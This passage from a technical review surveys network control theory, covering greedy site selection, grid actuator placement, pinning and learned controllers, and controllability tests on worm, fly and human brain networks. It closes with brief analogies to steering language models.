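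Choosing 10 sites out of 2,701 this way takes 26,965 evaluations. Checking every set of ten would take about 5.6 × 10²⁷.

The risk is that an early choice looks poor once the later ones are in place. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, showed that for some measures this can only do limited damage, because the measures are submodular, meaning that they have diminishing returns. Adding a site s to a small set A must help at least as much as adding it to any larger set B that contains A:

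f(A ∪ {s}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {s}) − f(B)

The rank is submodular. In the star with a hub and two leaves, adding an input at one leaf raises the rank by 1 if only the hub already has an input, but doesn't raise it if the other leaf has one too. For any submodular measure that never falls when a site is added, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible improvement, by a 1978 theorem. No fast algorithm can guarantee more for such measures in general, unless P = NP.

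| Measure of the Gramian W | What a high value means | Guarantee for greedy search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace of W | A large response to a pulse | Finds the best set |
| Rank of W | Many dimensions within reach | At least 63% |
| Logarithm of the determinant of W | A large volume of states within reach | At least 63% |
| Minus the trace of W⁻¹ | Low average energy | Above zero, but often tiny |
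| Smallest eigenvalue of W | Low worst-case energy | Usually none |

The trace has the best guarantee because each site contributes a fixed amount regardless of which others are chosen, so one can sort the sites and take the top ten. But in the earlier row of three nodes, the trace didn't reflect the hard directions and was highest for the one node that couldn't control the network.

The guarantee for the determinant applies to its logarithm. If the best set raises the logarithm by 20, the greedy set might raise it by only 12.6, which makes the reachable volume about 40 times smaller than with the best set. The guarantee also requires that inputs already in place make the network controllable, because otherwise the determinant starts at zero, which has no logarithm.

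The smallest eigenvalue has no such guarantee, as a network of two unconnected nodes shows. An input at either node cannot affect the other, so the smallest eigenvalue stays at zero and either first choice appears useless, even though inputs at both nodes together control the network. Summers and colleagues give a connected example with three nodes, in which adding an input at node 3 raises the smallest eigenvalue by 0.001 if only node 2 already has an input, but by 0.033 if nodes 1 and 2 both do.

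### An error in the theory

Summers and colleagues also stated a theorem that average energy has diminishing returns, but it is false. Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, traced the error to a step in the proof which assumes that if one matrix is larger than another, its square is larger too. This is true of positive numbers but not always of matrices. Olshevsky's counterexample has two states and five possible inputs. Adding inputs 3 and 4 lowers the energy measure by 0.003449 when inputs 1 and 2 are in place, but by 0.003509 when input 5 is also in place.

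That violation is under 2%, and Olshevsky built it by working backwards from the faulty step, so it may rarely matter in practice. Summers and Kamgarpour (2017), in *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics*, looked for a guarantee that survives. They use two numbers: γ, which is 1 if a measure has diminishing returns and lower if it doesn't, and α, which is 0 if returns never diminish and up to 1 if they do. Greedy search then achieves at least this fraction of the best improvement:

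(1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ))

With γ = 1, the guarantee is 63% of the best improvement for α = 1 and 99.5% for α = 0.01. For average energy, they proved that γ is above zero whenever existing inputs already control the network. The resulting guarantee can still be weak, because their lower limit on γ contains the square of a ratio between small and large eigenvalues. If that ratio is one thousandth, the guarantee can fall to about a millionth of the best improvement. For the smallest eigenvalue, their lower limit is above zero only if each site could control the whole network on its own.

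Greedy search does far better than this in simulations. Summers and Kamgarpour found that it averaged over 90% of the optimum for both of these measures on random 16-node networks, which are small enough to check every set of four nodes. Summers and colleagues used the determinant to choose 7 nodes out of 25, and the chosen set beat 99.93% of the alternatives. The theorem doesn't explain that result, because every possible set of 7 scored above 63% of the optimum.

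Their comparison of measures is more useful. Across 10,000 random systems, a greedy search for the largest smallest eigenvalue produced, on average, a slightly lower value than a greedy search for low average energy. Someone who cares about the worst case, which the smallest eigenvalue measures, may therefore do better to search with another measure.

### Ten links for the European grid

Summers and colleagues applied the method to a simplified model of the European power grid with 74 buses, the junctions where lines meet. Each bus has a generator, described by its rotor angle and frequency, so the state has 148 numbers. The actuators are high-voltage direct-current links, whose electronics can adjust the power at both ends quickly enough to damp swings between generators. A link could join any two buses, so the task was to choose ten links from 2,701 candidates.

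The best three lines under the trace were long and ran diagonally across the continent, and the next group was concentrated in the south-east. Lines chosen with the determinant were generally longer and more evenly spread, and no bus had more than one. Both sets acted on swings that fade slowly, but Summers and colleagues call the two sets quite different, even though only the method of reducing the Gramian to one number had changed.

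This is a calculation on a model, and they stress that it leaves out important political and economic issues. It also treats the links as ideal sources that can inject current instantly. Real equipment saturates, meaning its output can't exceed some maximum, and a limit on energy doesn't capture this. In the earlier two-node example, where each node keeps half its value and node 1 passes on a tenth, raising node 2 to 1 takes a finite energy. But if the signal must stay between −2 and 2, node 1 can never exceed 4 and node 2 can never exceed 0.8, however long the controller runs. Node 2 therefore can't reach 1, although the Gramian would still class it as controllable.

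The best placement can also depend on the operating point, and Summers and colleagues linearised the grid around one operating condition for each candidate placement. The pull between two generators depends on the sine of the difference between their rotor angles, so the strength of the linearised connection is proportional to the cosine of that difference. Suppose two sites each have one line to the generator that needs damping, with strengths of 1 and 0.8. When both lines are lightly loaded, the site with the stronger line is better. If heavy load then opens an angle of 60 degrees across only the stronger line, its effective strength halves to 0.5 and the other site becomes better. A placement therefore needs checking at several loads, just as a steering dose needs checking on several prompts.

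### Sites that need impossible inputs

Driver nodes chosen by maximum matching perform poorly in practice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Physical controllability of complex networks*, used matching to find driver nodes for random networks, calculated the lowest-energy signals for reaching a random target state, and ran the network to check whether it reached that state. They counted a network as physically controllable if its Gramian was well-conditioned enough for the calculation to reach the target at the required precision.

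Failures were most common where the driver count was lowest. Among random networks with an average of four connections per node, only about 10% were physically controllable at the worst setting. With an average of six or eight connections, the share was close to zero across most of the range in which matching gives the fewest drivers. With few drivers, the control chains are long, so control takes a lot of energy.

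*The paradox of controlling complex networks*, an earlier paper by the same group, reports the same problem in 18 real networks. Fifteen were uncontrollable in practice with the drivers found by matching. Adding an input to every node that failed to reach its target made 17 of the 18 controllable. The group also studied a chain of resistors and capacitors, and found that one more input near the middle cut the control energy by many orders of magnitude. All these results are numerical, including the circuit's energies, which the group calculated from the circuit equations. The matching count is best treated as a lower limit on the number of inputs needed.

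### Pinning a few nodes

Many engineered networks only need their parts to agree. Generators have to turn at the same frequency, and vehicles in a convoy should match speeds. In pinning control, a few nodes receive feedback that pulls them towards a reference, and the network's own connections pull the others along:

dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ) + σ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + κδᵢ(s − xᵢ)

Here f describes how node i would behave on its own, aᵢⱼ is the connection from node j, σ scales the strength of all the connections, and s is the reference. The control gain κ sets the strength of the feedback, and δᵢ is 1 for pinned nodes and 0 for the rest. The reference must be a motion that a single node could follow on its own. Once every node follows it, the last two terms are zero, so keeping the nodes on the reference takes no control energy unless there are disturbances.

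Pinning one vehicle is enough to bring a whole convoy to the reference speed, provided that each vehicle would otherwise hold its speed and that two-way connections link the whole group. The sum of the squared speed errors falls as long as any two neighbours' speeds differ or the pinned vehicle is off the reference, so it can stop falling only when every error is zero.

The choice of pinned vehicle affects how fast errors fade. In a row of three vehicles with connections of strength 1 and very strong feedback, the slowest error fades at a rate of 0.38 per unit of time if the pinned vehicle is at the end, and at a rate of 1 if it is in the middle. The middle vehicle is therefore the best one to pin, even though the middle node could not control the three-node row in the earlier energy table. That limitation doesn't matter here because the ends are supposed to be equal. With a pin at one end,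 the slowest error takes about 2.6 time units to fall by 63% in a row of three vehicles and about 4,000 in a row of 100. This delay grows roughly as the square of the row's length, much more slowly than the energy needed for full control, which grows exponentially.

Chaotic oscillators are harder to pin because each one amplifies small errors, which the connections have to overcome. *Pinning Complex Networks by a Single Controller* (2007) simulated 500 of them with only one pinned (0.2% of the nodes). The strength of the connections changed during each run, ending at 6.2 for one type of oscillator and 39.6 for another. Pinning a single node therefore relies on strong connections in the rest of the network.

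In simulations that Liu and Barabási review, pinning more nodes always helped, and pinning the best-connected nodes first worked better than choosing at random. Matching, by contrast, tends to avoid hubs. The control gain could be too high as well as too low. *Pinning-controllability of complex networks* also uses simulated chaotic oscillators to check its method for judging how many nodes to pin and how strongly.

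(The pull need not come from an outside signal. Muolo and Kato (2025), in *Equivalence of additive and parametric pinning control protocols*, showed that changing the parameters of the pinned nodes has an equivalent effect in weakly coupled oscillators. Their argument uses an approximation that tracks only each oscillator's phase, and they checked it by simulation.)

### Controllers that learn

When a network is strongly nonlinear and the goal is more complicated than agreement, a formula for the best input may not exist. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Control of Dynamics on Graphs*, Asikis, Böttcher and Antulov-Fantulin (2021) instead trained a neural network that computes a signal for each driver node from the current state. To train it, they simulated the controlled system, measured how far it ended up from the goal, calculated gradients back through every step of the simulation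 and adjusted the neural network's weights. The method requires the system's equations and a complete measurement of its state.

The largest synchronisation test by Asikis and colleagues had 1,024 oscillators. The learned controller used about 86% less energy than a standard feedback rule and synchronised the oscillators about 1% better. However, around 70% of the nodes were drivers, so the test provides little evidence about small driver sets. The energy comparison also favours the learned controller, because the researchers multiplied the feedback rule's gain by 10,000 to make it synchronise comparably well and did not try more refined ways of tuning it.

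The other test was a simulated epidemic on a 32-by-32 grid of communities. The outbreak began in one quadrant, and the goal was to keep the peak low in another. The control signals could total at most 600 at any time, so this is one of the few cases here with a hard limit on the inputs.

| Controller | Peak share infected | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.2% | 0 |
| Random inputs | 21.0% | 4,689 |
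| Reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 6,358 |
| Network trained through the simulation | 7.8% | 8,357 |
| Constant inputs in the protected quadrant | 6.8% | 14,063 |

The simplest targeted method gave the lowest peak. The learned controller came within one percentage point of that peak while using 41% less energy, mostly because it could reduce its effort after the wave had passed. The comparison covers a single starting outbreak, and the controllers spread their effort over many nodes.

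In a companion paper, *Implicit energy regularization of neural ordinary-differential-equation control*, Böttcher, Antulov-Fantulin and Asikis (2021) compared the method's energy use with the exact minimum on linear networks and found that it came close, even though the training did not penalise energy. Learning therefore seems able to find good signals for given sites, but the sites came from other methods.

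### Dividing effort among sites

A site need not be simply in or out. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, gives each of m candidate sites a share pᵢ of a fixed total effort. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, and the Gramian for the targets is

W(p) = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … + pₘWₘ

The best shares either maximise the determinant of W(p) or minimise the trace of its inverse. Both problems are convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, and standard software can find it without searching through combinations. Sato proved that best shares exist whenever some choice of shares can control the targets. When the candidate sites and the targets are the same nodes, the best shares are also unique for almost every time span.

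These shares don't rank sites by influence. Suppose that each of two sites moves only its own target, and that at full effort a unit change costs an energy of 1 at site A and 100 at site B:

| Goal | Share for A | Share for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest reachable volume for both targets | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest average energy for both targets | 9% | 91% |
| Either measure, with only A's target | 100% | 0% |

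Minimizing average energy puts most of the effort at the weaker site because its target takes more energy to reach. Without that target, most of the effort goes to the stronger site. Sato shows more generally that restricting the targets can fundamentally change the best division of effort.

The method can also produce small sets of control sites. If effort can go to any site, Carathéodory's theorem implies that at least one optimal way to divide it for r targets uses at most r(r+1)/2 sites. One target needs one site and three targets need at most six, however many candidate sites there are. This bound holds only for the linear model. Sato tested the method on brain networks from 88 people, not on an engineered system.

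### Conditions the successes share

The methods worked when someone knew the equations and connection strengths, and when the goal was narrower than full control. The pinning and learned controllers also measured the state as they went, so they could correct errors instead of relying on one precisely calculated signal. Very few inputs were enough only when the network could hold the target state by itself and its connections were strong enough to spread the correction. The evidence comes from simulations and from proofs about idealised equations, mostly with no limit on the size of the inputs.

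A language model meets the conditions on knowledge and measurement unusually well, but a behaviour such as answering in French may not sustain itself the way synchronised motion does.

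## Tests on worm and fly nervous systems

Engineers can usually write down the equations of a power grid, but neuroscientists often have only a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect and by how many contacts. In the best-known experimental success of network control, researchers used such a diagram to predict which neurons a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, needs for normal movement.

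### From touch to muscle

The worm crawls backwards when touched gently near its head and forwards when touched near its tail. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, treated this response as a target control problem. The inputs are the touch-sensing neurons, three for the front and two for the rear, and the outputs are the 95 muscles of the body wall. The wiring diagram has 279 neurons, joined by 2,194 one-way synapses and 1,028 gap junctions, which are electrical contacts that can pass current in both directions. Of these neurons, 124 connect directly to muscles.

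Yan and colleagues linearised the network around its resting state and calculated the rank for output control, treating the connection strengths as free parameters. This rank is the number of muscles that touch signals can move independently, which is 89 in the intact worm. They then deleted each of the 103 classes of neuron from the wiring diagram in turn and recalculated the rank.

A few touch neurons can control so many muscles, at least on paper, because signals take routes of different lengths and arrive at different times. The limit comes from bottlenecks. If a group of muscles receives fewer independent signals than it has members, some of those muscles can't move separately. Deleting a neuron matters only where signals are already scarce:

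| Neuron deleted | Muscles in the group | Independent signals, before and after | Controllable muscles, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDB | 7 | 5, then 4 | 5, then 4 |
| DD04, DD05 or DD06 | 15 | 13, then 12 | 13, then 12 |
| DD01, DD02 or DD03 | 16 | 27, then 26 | 16, then 16 |

Without PDB, touch signals still reach all seven muscles in its group, so none of them should be paralysed. The worm should only lose some fine control.

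Most deletions left the count at 89. Deleting any one of nine classes lowered it: the seven main classes of motor neuron, an interneuron class called AVA that passes commands to them, and PDB. Repeating the calculation with motor neurons as the outputs added three interneuron classes, for a total of 12. PDB had no known role, but earlier experiments had already linked the other eleven to movement, so those eleven show only that the method can recover known results.

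### The ablation experiments

To test the new predictions, Yan and colleagues killed single neurons with a laser, filmed the worms crawling on food, and compared them with worms that had a mock procedure. Software reduced each posture to four numbers, which together capture about 95% of the variation in the worm's shape.

| Neuron killed | Predicted to matter | Worms (mock-treated) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
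| PDB | Yes | 43 (35) | Fewer sharp turns towards the belly |
| DD04 | Yes | 18 (23) | Less tail movement |
| DD05 | Yes | 48 (58) | Less tail movement |
| DD02 | No | 52 (58) | No significant change |
| DD03 | No | 21 (23) | No significant change |

The clearest effect was on the deep bends called omega turns. Mock-treated worms made 81.9% of these towards the belly, and worms without PDB made 63.8% (P < 0.0005). The test covered more than 125 turns from only 78 worms, so some worms must have contributed more than one. Treating those turns as independent may overstate the certainty. Other measures of body bending also differed, but with P-values between 0.015 and 0.043, which would be weak evidence alone.

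Five correct predictions out of five is a good result, especially for the DD neurons, which look alike in the diagram. The two negative results are less convincing, however, because the measure that detected the effects of DD04 and DD05 describes small movements of the head and tail and could miss a defect in the middle of the body. Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018), in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework*, warn that the posture measures can miss even severe damage. A mutant in which all neurons transmit signals poorly usually overlaps with normal worms on these measures.

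The experimenters filmed spontaneous crawling, while the calculation concerned the response to touch. Both behaviors use many of the same motor neurons, so the test is relevant, but touching the worms would have been a more direct test.

### What the predictions depend on

A connectome contains mistakes, so Yan and colleagues randomly deleted weak connections, added new ones and rewired existing ones, running each setting 200 times. The predictions for PDB and the seven motor classes held after as many as 100 changes. The prediction for AVA was the least stable. Towlson and colleagues later found that the predictions also held after 420 deletions, about 14% of the weak connections.

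Random changes don't test for systematic gaps. Nobody had fully mapped a small part of the worm's rear, and earlier researchers had estimated the number of muscle connections for some motor neurons on its back from the average for their class. Towlson and colleagues think these estimates are probably close, but accept that missing connections could have made some predictions incomplete or wrong.

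They also suspect that treating each gap junction as two ordinary arrows overstates how much the worm can control. When they left gap junctions out, the method recovered all of its original predictions and identified three more classes for muscle control, AVB, PVC and RID. Other experiments have linked all three to movement. For control of the motor neurons, the method identified two classes with no known role in movement, AVJ and PVR, which would make a useful further test.

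The method misses some neurons that matter, since killing SMB or RIV clearly affects movement but neither is among the 12 classes. It predicts which muscles are likely to lose independence, but not what will go wrong as a result. The worm doesn't need to move 89 muscles independently, since four numbers describe most of its postures. It is therefore unclear why losing independent control of one muscle should affect its behaviour at all.

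The assumption about how fast cells lose their activity is a more serious problem. Towlson and colleagues report a proof that the count holds if all neurons share one decay rate and all muscles share another, but they haven't explored the realistic case in which every cell has its own. Cowan and colleagues' argument about self-loops implies that independent decay rates would make every muscle that a touch signal reaches controllable, and deleting PDB would change nothing. Towlson and colleagues answer that this result requires the same signal to enter every node. But the result also holds when the signal enters only some nodes, as long as every other node is downstream of one of them.

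The prediction about PDB therefore makes more sense as a claim about practical control. Muscle cells in the same worm probably have such similar decay rates that a shared signal would have to be very large to drive them to different states.

### Would a simpler rule have worked?

Jiang and Lai, who also criticized linear control in their work on ecosystems and genes, rejected the worm result. They calculated that full control of the worm's network needs 101 signals. The worm has only 86 sensory neurons, so signals to these can't control the whole network. They also gave each cell the linear score they had used for pollinators and genes, which is the share of minimum driver sets that include it. The average was 23% for sensory neurons, 21% for interneurons, 22% for motor neurons and 40% for muscle cells. Jiang and Lai call this ranking biologically meaningless because neurons control muscles,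 not the reverse.

These figures concern full control. Muscles appear in driver sets so often because they are where the connections end, like the leaves of a star network, and often need signals of their own. Yan and colleagues instead asked how many muscles the touch neurons can control, and the answer doesn't depend on which driver set a program returns. So this part of the objection doesn't refute their calculation, though it is a good reason not to rank neurons by how often they are drivers.

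Jiang and Lai also argue that control theory is unnecessary here because signals simply have to travel from sensory neurons to motor neurons. This is a fair challenge, since a correct prediction is less impressive if an easier rule gives the same answer. Several simple rules are available for comparison:

| Rule for choosing neurons | Picks out PDB? | Separates DD04 and DD05 from DD02 and DD03? |
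| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting it cuts muscles off from touch | No | No |
| It has many connections | No | Probably not |
| Many routes lead to it from sensory neurons | No | No |
| It connects directly to a muscle | Yes, with 123 others | No |
| Deleting it lowers the number of controllable muscles | Yes | Yes |

A baseline using only reachability would have predicted no effect from deleting any single neuron class, because Yan and colleagues checked that each deletion leaves a path from the touch neurons to the muscles. Jiang and Lai counted routes of up to seven steps from the sensory neurons to each motor neuron. They found between a million and 100 million, with little systematic difference between motor neurons. These counts can't account for the difference between DD05 and DD02, which is evidence against Jiang and Lai's own explanation.

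The neuron's position is a better rival explanation. DD04 and DD05 are nearer the tail than DD02 and DD03, so even without calculating any ranks, one might expect their loss to affect the tail. Researchers could test the two explanations by killing other motor neurons near the tail whose deletion leaves the count unchanged. Position alone predicts a stiff tail, whereas the control calculation predicts no effect.

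### Pairs, triplets and growing worms

Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, extended the method to combinations of neurons, without responding to Jiang and Lai's objection. Deleting any one of 20 neurons lowers the count. Among the 38,781 possible pairs, they found 57 in which neither neuron matters alone but losing both does. Among about 3.6 million triplets, 46 have no member or pair that matters alone, but losing all three neurons does. Another 1,381 triplets include at least one neuron that matters alone, but deleting all three reduces control by more than their members and pairs explain.

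VA09 and VA10 are one such pair. They and two other neurons supply two muscles, and the four neurons together probably carry three independent signals. Losing either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals for the two muscles, but losing both probably leaves only one.

Nobody has yet tested these calculations on worms. Thirty of the 57 pairs include neurons whose connections are partly or entirely missing from the diagram. Joint effects may appear rare because the measure detects only whether control is lost, not how much harder it has become. The measure also can't find cases in which a second deletion repairs the damage from the first, because deleting neurons never raises the count.

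*The Controllability of Caenorhabditis elegans Neural Network from Larva to Adult* (2025) also relies on computation alone. It used connectomes from eight stages of development, which grow from 161 neurons with 675 synapses to 180 neurons with 1,933. The share of neurons that must be drivers falls as the worm matures, as expected in a denser network, but the muscles become harder to control after the early larval stages. The paper suggests that the nervous system shifts resources from basic movement to functions such as egg-laying, an explanation that is consistent with the counts but not tested by them.

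### Measuring signals instead of inferring them

Wiring diagrams omit much of what determines whether one neuron affects another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured directly how neurons in the worm's head affect each other. They used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds while recording calcium, a sign of neural activity, throughout the head. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

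Only 1,310 neuron pairs, or 6%, met a strict standard for a functional connection, which required that activating one neuron reliably changed the other. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no such effect, while some neurons responded strongly without any direct connection.

To allow for indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, with connection strengths taken from synapse counts and signs estimated from gene activity. Neuron pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than using the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the agreement, though it remained poor.

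Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that diffuse to cells the neurons don't touch. The neuron RID, for example, strongly affected three types of neuron that it was expected to barely influence, based on the wiring. These responses were weaker or absent in mutants with a defect in this kind of signalling. 53 pairs of neurons appeared to communicate only in this way.

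This matters for structural control, which doesn't require connection strengths but does require every connection and its direction. A single connection missing from the map could bypass a predicted bottleneck, so that deleting the neuron there would have no effect. However, the atlas doesn't test the predictions about PDB or the DD neurons, because it covers only the head. The worms were also immobilised, and their strain normally moves much more slowly than ordinary worms. Neurons that don't meet the standard for a functional connection may still be connected.

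Well-connected neurons, or hubs, may matter more for activity across the whole brain than they do in driver sets. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes experiments in which inhibiting several hubs disrupted the correlations between neurons throughout the worm's brain.

### Simulating a fly

The fruit fly's nervous system has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm's. Recent models simulate its connectome as a network of spiking neurons. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier model of this kind predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and that experiments confirmed most of the predictions. They applied that model's settings, without training, to a connectome of 172,433 neurons that covers the brain and nerve cord.

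They first tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, using success criteria written in advance, and seven passed. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input usually carried a signal, while those that supplied 0.03% or less did not. A path in the diagram was therefore not enough to ensure that a signal got through, but connection strength was a good guide to which paths worked.

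Some failures had a clear cause. The neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump supplies only 0.5% of the synapses on the motor neuron it drives, and in the model the signal didn't get through. In a real fly, gap junctions help carry the signal, but the connectome leaves them out. Adding a connection by hand to represent them made the pathway work.

Minnick and colleagues then placed the network in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources hidden among obstacles. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the fly reached 18%. But Liu and colleagues found that similar shuffling usually changed the number of driver nodes only a little. The number of driver nodes therefore leaves out much of the wiring that made this behaviour possible.

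The simulation still differs from a real fly. Two hand-written rules link the network to its body, and strongly activating a steering neuron on one side turns the simulated fly the wrong way. In one part of the brain, an odour activates 68% of the cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, unless the researchers weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

Others have used fly models to look for small sufficient sets. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published walking circuit of 148 neurons. All but three of these neurons receive the stimulus or drive the muscles, and the search had to keep them. The other three are interneurons, which the search was allowed to remove. The circuit passed on all 32 new draws of the model's parameters, and removing any of the three interneurons stopped it from working.

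Whether this set is unique depends on how much error one accepts. Removing one of the three interneurons lowered the walking score by 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, but replacing it with a different neuron cut the loss to 0.078, which is acceptable if the permitted loss is 0.10 but not if it is 0.05. The set also depends on the task, since the best sets found for two tasks shared only three of the 11 removable neurons that appeared in either set. In one model of the nerve cord, the search did no better than removing neurons at random.

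Mahdavi and colleagues also discuss the proposed fly "effectome", a map of how strongly neurons affect one another, like the worm atlas but for a much larger brain. Analyses under this name have used the connectome to identify circuits that should dominate the brain's activity. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that such a circuit is not necessarily sufficient for a particular behaviour.

### When the weights are known

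A trained neural network avoids most of these difficulties. Its files contain every connection and its strength, no signals travel outside those connections, and anyone running it can record every activation. Yan and colleagues needed 182 ablated worms to test five neurons. An experimenter can silence a neuron in a language model, restore it exactly and repeat the same prompt, so differences between individual animals don't affect the result.

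However, the calculation that picked out PDB would be of little use in Llama 3.1 8B. It works in the worm because some groups of muscles depend on only a few neurons. In Llama, all the neurons in a layer write to the same residual stream, so deleting one wouldn't create a bottleneck, and the calculation would class every neuron as unnecessary. The fly simulations suggest using the strengths of the connections instead.

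The worm experiments also tested which neurons a behaviour needs, which is different from finding neurons that can produce it. Killing PDB weakened the worm's tendency to turn towards its belly, but Yan and colleagues didn't activate PDB to see whether that would strengthen it. Both experiments are easy in a language model, where researchers can set a neuron's activation to zero or raise it above its usual value.

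## Tests on human brains

Nobody has mapped every neuron in a human brain, so researchers who apply network control to it use a much coarser diagram whose nodes are regions of many millions of neurons. They want to calculate where to stimulate. Doctors already implant stimulators to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, but Khambhati, Kahn and colleagues (2019) point out in *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans* that doctors still tune these devices by hand. Even a roughly correct calculation of good sites would help.

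### A model built from white-matter scans

Gu and colleagues, whose ranking of 234 brain regions was discussed earlier, scanned eight adults three times each with diffusion imaging, which detects how water moves along nerve fibres. They used software to trace the likely paths of fibre bundles and took the number of paths between two regions as the strength of their connection. These scans can't show which way a fibre carries signals or whether it excites or inhibits, so every connection in the model is positive and equally strong in both directions.

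They scaled the table of strengths so that activity would die away, then used it as A in the linear rule. A region's activity at the next step is therefore a weighted sum of its neighbours' current activity. They did not fit the weights to recordings of brain activity.

They scored each region by average and modal controllability, and by a third measure, boundary controllability, which is high for regions that lie between groups of closely linked regions. They then checked which of eight brain systems the 30 top regions on each measure belonged to, adjusting for the size of each system:

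| Measure | System | Share of top regions | Share if spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average controllability | Default mode (most active at rest) | 30% | 12.5% |
| Modal controllability | Two systems for cognitive control | 32% | 25% |
| Boundary controllability | Two systems for attention | 34% | 25% |

Gu and colleagues concluded that the default mode system helps the brain move between many easily reached states, and that the cognitive control systems help it reach difficult ones. The second and third shares are only modestly above what an even spread would give. The link between controllability and number of connections was much stronger, and it also appeared in 85 other adults and in a map of 95 areas of the macaque brain.

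They also concluded from the tiny eigenvalues described earlier that a single region can in theory control the whole brain, though they accepted that this would be extremely hard in practice.

### The dispute over single regions

Tu and colleagues repeated the calculation on four other sets of human scans. For control from one region, the smallest eigenvalues were slightly negative, averaging between about −8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and −2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A Gramian can't have negative eigenvalues, so these numbers are rounding errors. The average that Gu and colleagues reported is closer to zero than any of them, so Tu and colleagues concluded that this calculation can't settle the question.

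They then limited the worst-case energy to 10¹⁰ and found that a 110-region brain network needed 46 to 52 control regions, depending on the order in which they added them. Adding the best-connected regions first was no better than adding regions at random.

Their other objection concerned the roles of the regions. They shuffled the connections of each brain network and compared how closely a region's rank in controllability followed its rank in total connection strength. A slope of 1 or −1 would mean that the ranks match exactly, in the same or the opposite order:

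| Dataset | People | Regions | Average controllability, real (shuffled) | Modal controllability, real (shuffled) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hagmann | 5 | 66 | 0.96 (0.92) | −0.94 (−0.91) |
| APOE-4 | 55 | 110 | 0.76 (0.83) | −0.76 (−0.83) |
| Rockland | 195 | 188 | 0.93 (0.90) | −0.97 (−0.88) |
| Autism | 94 | 264 | 0.88 (0.86) | −0.84 (−0.84) |

The relationship survives shuffling because it follows from the definitions. When all the weights are small, the average controllability of region j is approximately

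1 + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ²

The 1 is the pulse, and the sum is the response of the region's neighbours one step later. A region with many strong connections therefore scores high in any such network, even one that doesn't resemble a brain. Gu and colleagues had derived this formula and noted that it makes a positive correlation mathematically expected.

Tu and colleagues also tested the result about brain systems by shuffling the connections while keeping the number each region had. The default mode system's adjusted share of the top 20 regions was 35% in the real network and 34% in the shuffled ones, so its high share reflects how many connections its regions have. But the share of the frontoparietal system, one of the two cognitive control systems, fell from 19% in the real network to 8% in the shuffled ones. The overall correlation between real and shuffled shares was 0.76, so the number of connections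 explains much of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

In *RE*, a 2019 reply, Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett agreed that the computed eigenvalues are hard to interpret but denied that this is evidence against control from one region. They relied on a proof that doesn't use the Gramian. *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks* (Menara, Gu and colleagues, 2017) had extended structural controllability to networks whose connections must be equally strong in both directions, a restriction that Lin's theorem doesn't allow for.

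The proof requires a path that starts at the chosen region and visits every other region exactly once. Setting all connections off this path to zero leaves a single row of regions. An input at the starting end can always control this row, as it could in the earlier row of three. As in Lin's theory, finding one choice of connection strengths that works is enough, so the proof doesn't require computing a tiny eigenvalue. Pasqualetti and colleagues report that the brain networks they studied have such a path from every region.

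They conceded that, in practice, controlling the brain from one region would take too much energy. They also correctly called the limit of 10¹⁰ arbitrary, although any practical count needs some limit.

Tu and colleagues had found that two worm connectomes need 18 and 21 driver nodes, so they thought it unlikely that a human brain needs only one. Pasqualetti and colleagues replied that the human network is more complex and that richer networks are easier to control. In *Brain controllability*, Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019) answered that the two kinds of network have almost the same density, with about 7% and 8% of possible connections present. A more likely explanation for the different numbers of driver nodes is that the worm's diagram includes the direction of connections and the human scans don't.

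Pasqualetti and colleagues also compared brain networks with eight kinds of random network and found that the brains had a distinctive combination of the three controllability scores. Suweis and colleagues traced the disagreement between this group and Tu and colleagues to the connection strengths. Tu and colleagues had reused the strengths from the real brains, whereas Pasqualetti and colleagues had drawn new ones from a distribution. Suweis and colleagues then simulated networks with strengths from a Pareto distribution, which gives many weak connections and a few very strong ones. Three kinds of random network looked different with one set of parameters, but alike when the researchers changed the parameters and normalised the strengths. The scores therefore can't be attributed to the wiring pattern unless the comparison also accounts for the strengths.

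Suweis and colleagues accepted the new proof as a potentially suitable way to test control from one region, but they did not accept the conclusions about what different regions do. Their position seems right. The proof shows only that one region can control the linear model for almost any set of connection strengths. Every region passes this test, so the result is no use for choosing a site. Language models present the same problem, since almost every component can move a single score. The proof also doesn't establish control of a real brain, because, as Suweis and colleagues point out, the enormous signals required would take the brain far outside the range where a linear model applies.

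### Correlations with age, injury and skill

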